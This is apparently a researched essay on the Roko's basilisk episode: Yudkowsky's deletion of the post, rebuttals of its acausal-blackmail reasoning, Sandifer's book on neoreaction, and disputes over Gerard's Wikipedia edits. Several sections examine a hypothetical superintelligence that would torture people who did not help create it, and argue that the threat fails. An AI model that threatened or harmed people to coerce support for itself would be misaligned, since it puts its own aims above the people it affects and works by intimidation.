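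Roko's argument does draw on Yudkowsky's ideas, though this is less damaging than it sounds. Yudkowsky taught that copies of you are you, that many-worlds is obviously correct, and that benefits and harms can be added up across people. He also proposed TDT, although the editors point out that his paper of some 120 pages put off the formal version of the theory. But he denied that an AI following CEV would torture anyone and that a rational agent gives in to acausal threats. Roko's argument needs both of those premises, so Yudkowsky could consistently accept the others and reject the conclusion.

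The editors' complaint about the ban is much stronger. When Yudkowsky deleted Roko's argument, he also deleted the extensive refutations in the comments. Frightened readers who could not discuss it on LessWrong began emailing RationalWiki's editors for help, so the editors wrote the article, including a long section meant to calm people down. LessWrong's moderators should have helped these readers themselves. Yudkowsky later called removing the post "a huge mistake".

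Yudkowsky gave his fullest defence on Reddit in August 2014. He wrote that he had yelled at Roko because he was shocked that someone who believed he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured had posted it publicly. He said he had never thought Roko's version was right, and he put the probability of a Friendly AI torturing people who hadn't helped it at about zero. But he worried that some unknown variant might work. He thought such an idea could only harm the people who heard it, so he treated Roko's post as an information hazard and removed it.

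His 2010 comment partly supports this. In it, he told people to ignore blackmail and didn't endorse Roko's claim about CEV. But he also wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences "an increased motive to do extremely evil things", and he spoke of "a genuinely dangerous thought". A reader in 2010 could reasonably have concluded that he took the threat seriously. Yudkowsky has admitted he should have made clear that he didn't agree with Roko.

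During this argument, Yudkowsky accused Gerard of malicious lying. In November Yudkowsky attacked the RationalWiki article, whose primary author, according to Sandifer, was Gerard. He called a sentence that attributed to TDT the view that punishing a copy of you is punishing you "either malicious or willfully ignorant". XiXiDu, a LessWrong user who often criticised Yudkowsky, replied that "malicious" was a huge exaggeration and quoted LessWrong's own wiki in support. Another user, TobyBartels, answered that Roko had only said one could reason that way, without advocating it, and that RationalWiki's editors might have misunderstood him. TobyBartels called this an error but wasn't convinced it was malicious.

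The sentence was wrong about TDT. A decision theory is a method for choosing actions that achieve an agent's goals, and it does not determine whether the agent should care about copies of itself. The 2021 article treats the two questions under separate headings, so the editors had fixed the mistake by then. They also complain that when Yudkowsky first discussed the basilisk on Reddit, about two and a half years after the deletion, he kept insisting that his opponents' arguments were flawed while refusing to say why. His refusal was a natural result of treating the subject as hazardous, but it gave his critics no way to check his claims. Even in August 2014, he explained one flaw with open reluctance and said he was withholding others.

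Rob Bensinger, a MIRI employee, published a list of corrections on LessWrong in October 2015. He wrote that other users had promptly rejected Roko's argument, and that critics had got its purpose backwards. Roko had argued that a CEV-guided AI would torture people, so nobody should build one. RationalWiki's editors had described the basilisk as an argument used to get people to donate, without naming anyone who had used it that way, and journalists had repeated the description. Bensinger added that philosophers still disagree about how to act in Newcomb's problem, which people who had only read jokes about the basilisk might not realize.

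The 2021 text reflects these corrections only in part. Its editors acknowledge the refutations in the original comments. They also quote Roko's wish to replace CEV and say that part of his motive was to point out a flaw in it. But their introduction repeats the version that Bensinger corrected, presenting the basilisk as a version of Pascal's wager that suggests people should support AI development financially.

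### How many people were frightened

The only individual case in the original record is an unnamed person at the institute who, Roko reported, had worried about the scenario to the point of "terrible nightmares". Yudkowsky's deletion notice refers to "at least some readers" without giving a number. The emails to RationalWiki's editors show that there were others, but not how many.

Later accounts were more dramatic. In 2012 Nitasha Tiku reported in the Observer, as a rumour, that a reader had suffered a nervous breakdown. In 2014 David Auerbach wrote in Slate that, according to Yudkowsky, Roko had given several users nightmares and brought them "to the point of breakdown". Wikipedia's article on LessWrong, which Gerard had edited, then credited Yudkowsky with saying that some readers had nervous breakdowns. A former Wikipedia administrator objected that none of the three sources cited for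 this supported it, and traced the claim through the Observer to Roko's remark about one person's nightmares. Auerbach's sentence comes closer to supporting the claim than the administrator allowed, but it goes further than the deletion notice, which supports the plural "readers" but doesn't mention breakdowns.

The best numbers come from a 2016 survey of LessWrong's scattered readership, which asked whether people had ever felt any sort of anxiety about the basilisk. Of the 1,606 who answered, 142 said yes, 189 said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 1,275 said no. About one in five had felt some anxiety, and more than half of those attributed it to their general disposition. Respondents chose to take part, so these percentages may not hold for all readers, and the question did not distinguish brief unease from weeks of lost sleep. The survey also came after six years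 of publicity about the basilisk. Still, the 142 who gave an unqualified yes were more than a handful, though far too few to suggest a community in panic.

Sandifer has given two incompatible accounts of the episode. In May 2016, while raising money for the book named after the basilisk, she answered her critics in Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, writing that the idea "didn't actually freak out a huge number of people" and that Yudkowsky did not believe in it. Six years later, in an interview, Current Affairs' *The Strange and Terrifying Ideas of Neoreactionaries*, she said that the "AI cultists, broadly speaking" had gone through "an epic meltdown-panic attack".

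Only the first of her accounts fits the evidence. People do exaggerate when telling stories aloud, but the interview contains other slips. Sandifer said Yudkowsky had warned that talking about the evil AI brings it into existence, when he actually warned that thinking about such an AI in detail could give it a motive to carry out its threats. She also gave the donations version of Roko's argument.

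In the same interview she credited Gerard with preserving the deleted discussion on RationalWiki, and said this was why anyone knows about it. That gives him too much credit, since Yudkowsky's ban was attracting attention anyway, but the copy has been useful. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, by the anthropologist Beth Singler, discusses the basilisk as a kind of religious belief and cites RationalWiki's copy as its source for Roko's post.

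### Why the threat fails

RationalWiki offers several rebuttals to anyone still worried about the basilisk. The first is that about a dozen conditions must all hold, including that this particular AI comes to exist, that it can reconstruct you, that it has no better use for its resources, and that the copy's pain matters to you as your own. Adding details like these can make a story feel more convincing while making it less likely. Ten independent conditions with a probability of 50% each have a joint probability of 0.5^10, or about 0.1%.

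The result depends heavily on the probability assigned to each condition. If each of the ten is 90% likely, multiplying gives 0.9^10, or about 35%, which would be alarming. The conditions also aren't independent. An AI that can reconstruct one dead person can probably reconstruct others, and if all ten conditions stood or fell together, their joint probability could be as high as the probability of a single condition. The editors have good reasons for thinking that some of the conditions are far less likely than 50%. For example, the information needed to rebuild a person who died centuries ago has probably been lost for good. The strength of the editors' argument comes from these reasons, since the multiplication only combines the estimates.

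A low probability also doesn't reassure someone who multiplies it by an enormous harm, as Yudkowsky had taught his readers to do. For example, when a commenter in the original thread thought that even one in a billion was too high a probability for Roko's AI, Roko replied that 10^50 lives were at stake. Dividing that by a billion still leaves 10^41 lives.

The "many gods" objection, which philosophers have long made to Pascal's wager, deals with this better. For every AI that punishes people who didn't donate, we can imagine another that punishes people who did. If the two are equally likely and their punishments equally severe, the threats cancel out. Yudkowsky made this point in the original discussion, and Roko accepted it in 2020. But in *Todays xkcd*, a user called RowanE pointed out that people will build any future AI, so we have some idea of what it will want. Suppose the first AI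 has a probability of one in a million and the second one in two million. The difference is tiny, but with a large enough punishment it would still favour donating.

Yudkowsky's own rebuttal concerns the AI's motive, so it doesn't require weighing tiny probabilities. Torturing people uses resources, and the AI gains nothing by threatening people who will refuse whatever happens. Jiro, another user in the same thread, replied that an AI might commit itself to punishing everyone who refuses, because some people would then give in. Suppose the AI gains 10 units from each person who gives in and loses 1 for each punishment. It gains overall if more than one person in eleven gives in. A general habit of refusing therefore protects people, but a small minority who give in could undo that protection.

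However, the AI would do even better to let people believe in the threat and then not carry it out. In the example above, Bob's decision can influence Alice only because she can read his program. Nobody can read the program of a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. Its eventual decision can't change what people imagine about it beforehand, so it would have no reason to torture anyone. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to get blackmailed in this way even on purpose. RationalWiki's editors agree, comparing a person who tries to model a superintelligence to an ant that tries to model a human. This objection doesn't require anyone to be brave, and it works even if TDT is correct and copies of you are you.

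### The basilisk and the 2025 book

Critics of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* still bring up the basilisk. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026), a July post on the blog West Coast Stat Views, quotes the software commentator Carl Brown, who says the idea came from the website of one of the book's authors and repeats Auerbach's line about breakdowns. Brown concedes that some people who fear AI reject every version of the basilisk. He thinks it still shows what powers rationalists ascribe to a superintelligence, and that outsiders who hear the story picture a machine that could raise the dead to torture them.

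The blogger goes further, writing of what "terrorized all these True Believers", and finds it absurd that anyone would fear for a computer character who shares their name. That is a reasonable objection to the premise about copies, but it has no bearing on the book. An AI that killed people only to use their resources for something else would have no reason to bring anyone back or to care who had donated.

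## "Neoreaction a Basilisk" and the claimed link to the far right

Sandifer's title pairs neoreaction with the basilisk, and rationalists objected to the pairing before the book was out. Neoreaction began with Yarvin, a programmer who started the blog Unqualified Reservations in 2007, where he described progressivism as a virus and called for a return to hierarchy under a single ruler. Nick Land, a philosopher who had left academic life, became the movement's other well-known writer. Yudkowsky has denounced neoreaction, so much of the argument about the book is over why it includes him.

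### How the title essay works

Sandifer begins with short critical accounts of Yudkowsky, Yarvin and Land, then moves far beyond them to discuss the horror writer Thomas Ligotti, the television series *Hannibal*, Milton's *Paradise Lost*, William Blake and Frantz Fanon, the Martinican psychiatrist who wrote about race and colonialism. Owlectomy, a blogger who had backed the Kickstarter campaign, called the result "philosophy-as-horror" and found it unusually readable for philosophy. A Goodreads reviewer (2017) explains that the second half of the essay develops Sandifer's own proposals for the left, on the assumption that disaster is probably coming anyway.

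The horror serves the argument. nickjagged, an admiring reviewer on StoryGraph, understands the book to say that each thinker's utopia contains an idea he can't bear to look at, and that Roko's basilisk is the model for all these ideas. Sandifer thinks the unbearable idea for white nationalists is invasion. In an excerpt posted on Eruditorum Press in May 2016, she writes that European culture is unique in never having been taken over by another, and proposes to imagine what identity might be like after such a takeover. Commenters brought up the Moors, the Mongols, the Ottomans and the Norman Conquest. These examples refute the historical claim, though it matters less to her than the fear of invasion does.

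Sandifer turns to Fanon for a theory of identity that doesn't start from whiteness. W.E.B. Du Bois had described the "double consciousness" of black Americans, who always saw themselves through the eyes of a contemptuous white world as well as their own. Fanon emphasised the performance that this world demanded. Sandifer asks whether such a divided mind could exist without the colonial cruelty that produced it, and answers that Yudkowsky has already designed one.

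Her example is timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's answer to Newcomb's problem. Sandifer argues that anyone who lived by it would have to watch themselves constantly from the predictor's point of view, even when choosing shoes or a job. She calls this a "self-imposed panopticon", after the prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is looking. She also thinks Yudkowsky wants to be watched this way, because he hopes that a future AI will run him as an immortal simulation, and imagining the predictor keeps him in touch with that machine much as a believer is in touch with Milton's God.

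This describes the theory poorly, though it fits the people whom the basilisk frightened, who did imagine a distant intelligence judging their choices. A prediction matters to a timeless decision theorist only when somebody makes one and acts on it. Nobody decides how much money to put in a box by predicting which shoes you'll wear, so the theory gives the same advice about shoes as common sense.

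Sandifer's objection to Newcomb's problem is weaker still. She says the obvious solution is to dismiss perfect predictors as silly, and that the theory's only real virtue is that it has one correct answer to the problem. But causal decision theory also has one answer, which is to take both boxes. Nor does the predictor have to be perfect. If it is right with probability p, a player who takes one box expects p × $1,000,000, and a player who takes both expects (1 − p) × $1,000,000 plus $1,000. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever p is above 0.5005. A friend who knows you moderately well could predict your choice that accurately, so dismissing perfect predictors doesn't remove the puzzle.

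### "One of the good guys"

Yudkowsky worried early on that the book would tie him to neoreaction. Sandifer replied on Eruditorum Press in May 2016 that "Eliezer Yudkowsky is not a neoreactionary" and that he explicitly rejected the philosophy and was hostile to its worst beliefs. She apologised for anything in her text that suggested otherwise and offered to change it if she could.

Sandifer openly gave other reasons for including Yudkowsky. She considered Yarvin's philosophy indefensible and thought Land was playing a supervillain, so she needed someone in the book who "wasn't evil". She called Yudkowsky a crackpot, a type she said she rather liked, and cited his lack of accomplishments in AI and GiveWell's verdict on his institute, though she conceded that computer science was well outside her field. She wrote that he was one of the book's good guys.

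Sandifer defended the title by saying that a book can contain people without equating them. Fanon and the socialist novelist China Miéville are in it too, and nobody would conclude that Yarvin was a socialist. But neither of them is in the title, and she admitted in the same post that the title was insinuating something. Nydwracu, a blogger active in both circles who had complained about the book, replied in the comments that it would feed a false story about Yudkowsky even if it had "nothing in it but pictures of Teletubbies". He had a point, since many more people see a title than read the disclaimer on the author's blog.

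Sandifer doesn't seem to have commented publicly on Yudkowsky's 2025 book. Her 2022 interview with Current Affairs was about neoreaction's ties to Silicon Valley and Republican politicians, with Yudkowsky's circle as part of the background.

### What rationalists made of it

Yudkowsky asked people to stop talking about the book, which he referred to only as "[CENSORED]". Sandifer reported this with some glee in Eruditorum Press' *Basilisk a Reaction*, where she collected the early responses. She had offered free copies to any rationalist or neoreactionary who wanted to attack the book, and several accepted. The most favourable rationalist response seems to have been a long series of posts by nostalgebraist, a novelist on Tumblr. Sandifer called his verdict mixed and said it led her to fix some passages in the manuscript. Psybersecurity, also on Tumblr, disliked the book, but she thought his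 reasons were sensible. She was promoting her book when she wrote these summaries, although she did include the criticism.

Mesh_cos wrote a harsher review several years later. The reviewer shares many of Sandifer's interests, including *Doctor Who* and continental philosophy, but thinks well of the rationalists. Mesh_cos finds the essay serviceable on Land and Yarvin but "rather pointless" on Yudkowsky, since the basilisk was someone else's idea. Mesh_cos accuses Sandifer of quoting Yudkowsky's reply to Roko without the part that explains his anger, and compares Roko's post to speculating that an incantation might set off a nuclear explosion and then posting the incantation for others to test. The reviewer also finds it embarrassing that Sandifer admires Land's prose and thought while sneering at Yudkowsky, whom mesh_cos considers much less objectionable, for writing fan fiction.

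That last complaint is the most telling, and it fits what Sandifer said about her own tastes. She approached these writers as a literary critic, and her interest in Land was literary. Readers with no stake in LessWrong noticed a related problem. Redbecca, for instance, thought Sandifer's readings sometimes did more to ridicule their subjects than to explain why anyone believed them.

### Three different claims about neoreaction

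People who link rationalists to neoreaction may mean that rationalists hold neoreactionary views, that neoreaction grew partly in rationalist forums, or that the two groups share premises. These claims need different evidence, but critics often treat evidence for one as support for all three.

The claim that rationalists in general hold neoreactionary views is false. In the 2016 survey that also asked about the basilisk, 28 of 3,060 respondents identified as neoreactionaries, or 0.92%, but the 3,060 include people who left the question blank. The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* lists 1,515 people with a stated affiliation, which puts the share at about 1.8%. It also lists 237 social democrats, 217 progressives and 126 socialists. Among the Americans, registered Democrats outnumbered registered Republicans by 358 to 72. Respondents chose their own labels, so some people with neoreactionary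 sympathies may have called themselves something else, though there would have to be a great many of them to change the result.

However, the survey can't show where neoreactionaries came from. A small movement could have drawn most of its members from LessWrong even if few LessWrong users belonged to it. If it had 40 committed members and 28 came from LessWrong, for example, those 28 would be 70% of the movement but only about 1% of the people who took the survey. The survey also took place in 2016, several years after the period in dispute.

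There is modest evidence that neoreaction grew partly in rationalist spaces. Yarvin commented on Overcoming Bias, LessWrong's predecessor, and TechCrunch reported that neoreactionaries would "crop-up on tech hangouts like Hacker News and Less Wrong". Sandifer wrote that a significant part of LessWrong had once been vocally neoreactionary and that more of its members had been willing to listen. She cited numerous people who had been active there, but named none of them as sources for this claim. Breitbart, the right-wing news site, claimed that the whole movement grew out of debates on LessWrong, which can't be right because Yarvin's blog is about two years older than the forum.

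Michael Anissimov is the critics' best individual case. He worked for Yudkowsky's institute for years, then became a neoreactionary and started a blog called More Right. In *Reliable Sources*, the 2024 profile of Gerard, he told TracingWoodgrains that he began reading Yarvin around 2008 or 2009, hid it from his colleagues, and spoke openly only after the institute let him go in 2012. Yudkowsky then denounced neoreaction, and rationalists who had at first linked to More Right backed away. Anissimov has an interest in presenting his politics as his own discovery, but his account also makes him look like an outcast, which he had less reason to invent. His case shows that a rationalist could become a neoreactionary, but also that the others didn't follow him.

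Scott Alexander, the most popular rationalist writer after Yudkowsky, is harder to classify. He wrote a sympathetic summary of neoreactionary thought and then a long refutation of it, the *Anti-Reactionary FAQ*. TracingWoodgrains calls the refutation the most comprehensive on the internet. Sandifer thought it got lost in details and that the summary was the better essay. If she is right, Alexander may have accidentally converted some readers, which would support the claim about where neoreactionaries came from but wouldn't make him a neoreactionary.

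Peter Thiel's funding is weaker evidence of a link to the far right than critics suppose. The New Statesman (2025) notes that he gave early funding to Yudkowsky's institute, and Sandifer points out that he also backed Yarvin. His support for both shows what interested him, but it evidently didn't make him and Yudkowsky agree about AI. Thiel has since said that regulating AI hastens the Antichrist, while Yudkowsky wants governments to halt AI development altogether.

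The claim about shared premises is the hardest to test, partly because Sandifer treated the connection as self-evident. The claim has some support. TracingWoodgrains, who defends the rationalists, describes LessWrong as a magnet for self-taught people cynical about institutions, and Yarvin's readers could be described the same way. A neoreactionary sympathiser on the forum once presented the movement as LessWrong's reasoning about probability with the political taboos removed. An idea can also be common among people who reject the label. In the survey, 67.8% of respondents were willing to have their children genetically modified for improvement. Wanting a healthier or cleverer child doesn't commit anyone to believing in a racial hierarchy, but a neoreactionary who brought up heredity would have found an audience already interested in it.

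Yarvin and Yudkowsky still reach very different political conclusions. Yarvin wants one person to rule, whereas Yudkowsky designed coherent extrapolated volition so that a few programmers couldn't impose their values on everyone else. In his one post about LessWrong, Yarvin called its members humourless servants of power. TracingWoodgrains takes this as evidence of mutual dislike, while Sandifer reads it as the bitterness of an ex-believer.

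### The charge of circular sourcing

TracingWoodgrains accuses Gerard of manufacturing much of the published evidence for the connection. The account begins in 2014, when Gerard edited RationalWiki's article on neoreaction to mention LessWrong and Anissimov. He then spent six months helping Sandifer with her book. Soon after publicising the fundraising campaign in May 2016, he stopped another editor from removing a reference to neoreaction from Wikipedia's article on LessWrong. When the same editor tried to put the reference in context by listing subjects that members discussed more often, Gerard asked for reliable sources.

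On 23 September 2016 Adam Riggio published an essay on Sandifer's book in the *Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective*. Gerard added the essay to the Wikipedia article as a source on neoreaction. Wikipedia doesn't let editors cite their own research, but TracingWoodgrains argues that Gerard's ideas went into a friend's book, then into a review by someone in the same circle, and then back to Wikipedia as an independent source.

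Public records support most of these steps, including the dated edits on both wikis and Gerard's own blog post about his work on the book. They don't show that anyone planned the sequence. TracingWoodgrains writes that Gerard and Sandifer "got another friend to review the book", but elsewhere calls Riggio only a friend of a friend, and he offers no evidence that they asked for the review. Riggio could have read a book by someone he knew of and liked it. The review was still a bad source for Gerard to add, because a reader who followed the footnote to it would not have learned that the editor who added it had worked on the book.

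Gerard's later edits were more one-sided. He had added a survey showing that fewer than 2% of the forum's members were neoreactionaries, but he later questioned its reliability and eventually deleted it when he gave neoreaction its own section. He also replaced a source for Yudkowsky's dislike of reactionaries with Riggio's essay, quoting it in a footnote as saying that Yudkowsky "counts many reactionaries among his fanbase". The rest of Riggio's sentence says that Yudkowsky finds their racist politics disgusting.

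Gerard also cited Breitbart and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a German newspaper, for the claim that neoreaction grew out of LessWrong. TracingWoodgrains suspects that both took it from Gerard's own articles. He calls this a guess, and his enquiries didn't settle it. One Breitbart writer couldn't remember the context, the other hadn't replied, and the newspaper said its notes no longer existed. The writers could instead have misread TechCrunch or heard the story from neoreactionaries.

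In 2019 a user called PDVk deleted the section on neoreaction, arguing that every source for it derived from earlier versions of the Wikipedia page or from RationalWiki. This was too sweeping, since the TechCrunch article did not draw on Riggio or Sandifer's book, and TracingWoodgrains himself considers the article accurate. Gerard took the matter to Wikipedia's noticeboard for fringe theories, and the section stayed. The circular sourcing had turned a passing remark in the press into one of the main points in Wikipedia's coverage of LessWrong.

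Gerard was careless with other facts on the subject. He told the same noticeboard that effective altruists kept rating "give all your money to avert Roko's basilisk" as an incredibly valuable form of charity. In the 2016 survey, respondents reported giving about $484,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation and $142,000 to MIRI, and no basilisk charity was on the list.

His methods also conflicted with his earlier advice. Years before, he and Sandifer had worked on an essay about Wikipedia's procedures that warned against using the reliable sources guideline as a bludgeon. On LessWrong he had joked that anyone ever quoted in a newspaper would laugh at the idea that newspapers were reliable.

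### The 2021 ban and Wikipedia's present article

Gerard's editing of Scott Alexander's Wikipedia article finally got him into trouble. In June 2020 Alexander announced that the New York Times was about to publish his real name against his wishes. Gerard quickly became the article's most active editor, and repeatedly inserted an obscure academic paper that Alexander had written under his real name. When the Times piece appeared in February 2021, Gerard boasted elsewhere that he had sent its reporter "SO MUCH material", and said he had encouraged the use of the real name.

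Wikipedia tells editors who are in a significant dispute with someone, on the site or off it, not to edit that person's biography. Gerard called the accusation of a conflict of interest bizarre and asked his critics to point to Wikipedia edits that proved it, even though the rule also covers disputes elsewhere. One of his supporters argued that a feud counts only if both sides take part, and another that sanctions should prevent harm rather than punish it. After Wugapodes, an uninvolved administrator, wrote a furious summary of the case, the editors voted to ban Gerard from editing about Alexander. TracingWoodgrains implies that the ban also ended his work on the LessWrong article.

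TracingWoodgrains found no response by Gerard to the ban. Gerard declined to be interviewed for the 2024 profile and doesn't seem to have published a detailed answer to it. Several LessWrong readers praised the profile's research but thought its account of Gerard's psychology went well beyond the evidence.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader complained that the profile understates the link between LessWrong and neoreaction. The reader wrote that the connection was no longer purely online, whatever had been true earlier, and cited Manifest, a forecasting conference popular with rationalists, and an afterparty that Yarvin held around it. Attending the party doesn't imply agreement with Yarvin, but it shows that some people in the two circles were still meeting in 2024, which the survey from eight years earlier doesn't cover. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *What Ever Happened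 To Neoreaction?* that the movement had by then fallen apart, because Trump's populism contradicted its contempt for ordinary voters and the alt-right took over its young audience. Current Affairs, introducing Sandifer's interview, saw a related "new right" gaining influence over candidates such as J.D. Vance, who later became vice president. Both accounts can be true if the movement dissolved and some of its ideas found better-connected supporters.

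Wikipedia's article on LessWrong had changed considerably by late November 2026. It now says that the forum's discussions of eugenics and evolutionary psychology attracted some people affiliated with neoreaction, that Yudkowsky has strongly rejected the movement, and that 0.92% of respondents in 2016 identified with it. The first statement is sourced to a June 2016 article about Thiel, published three months before Riggio's essay. The citations of Breitbart and the German newspaper are gone. Riggio's essay is still cited, but now for the statement that Yudkowsky rejects neoreaction.
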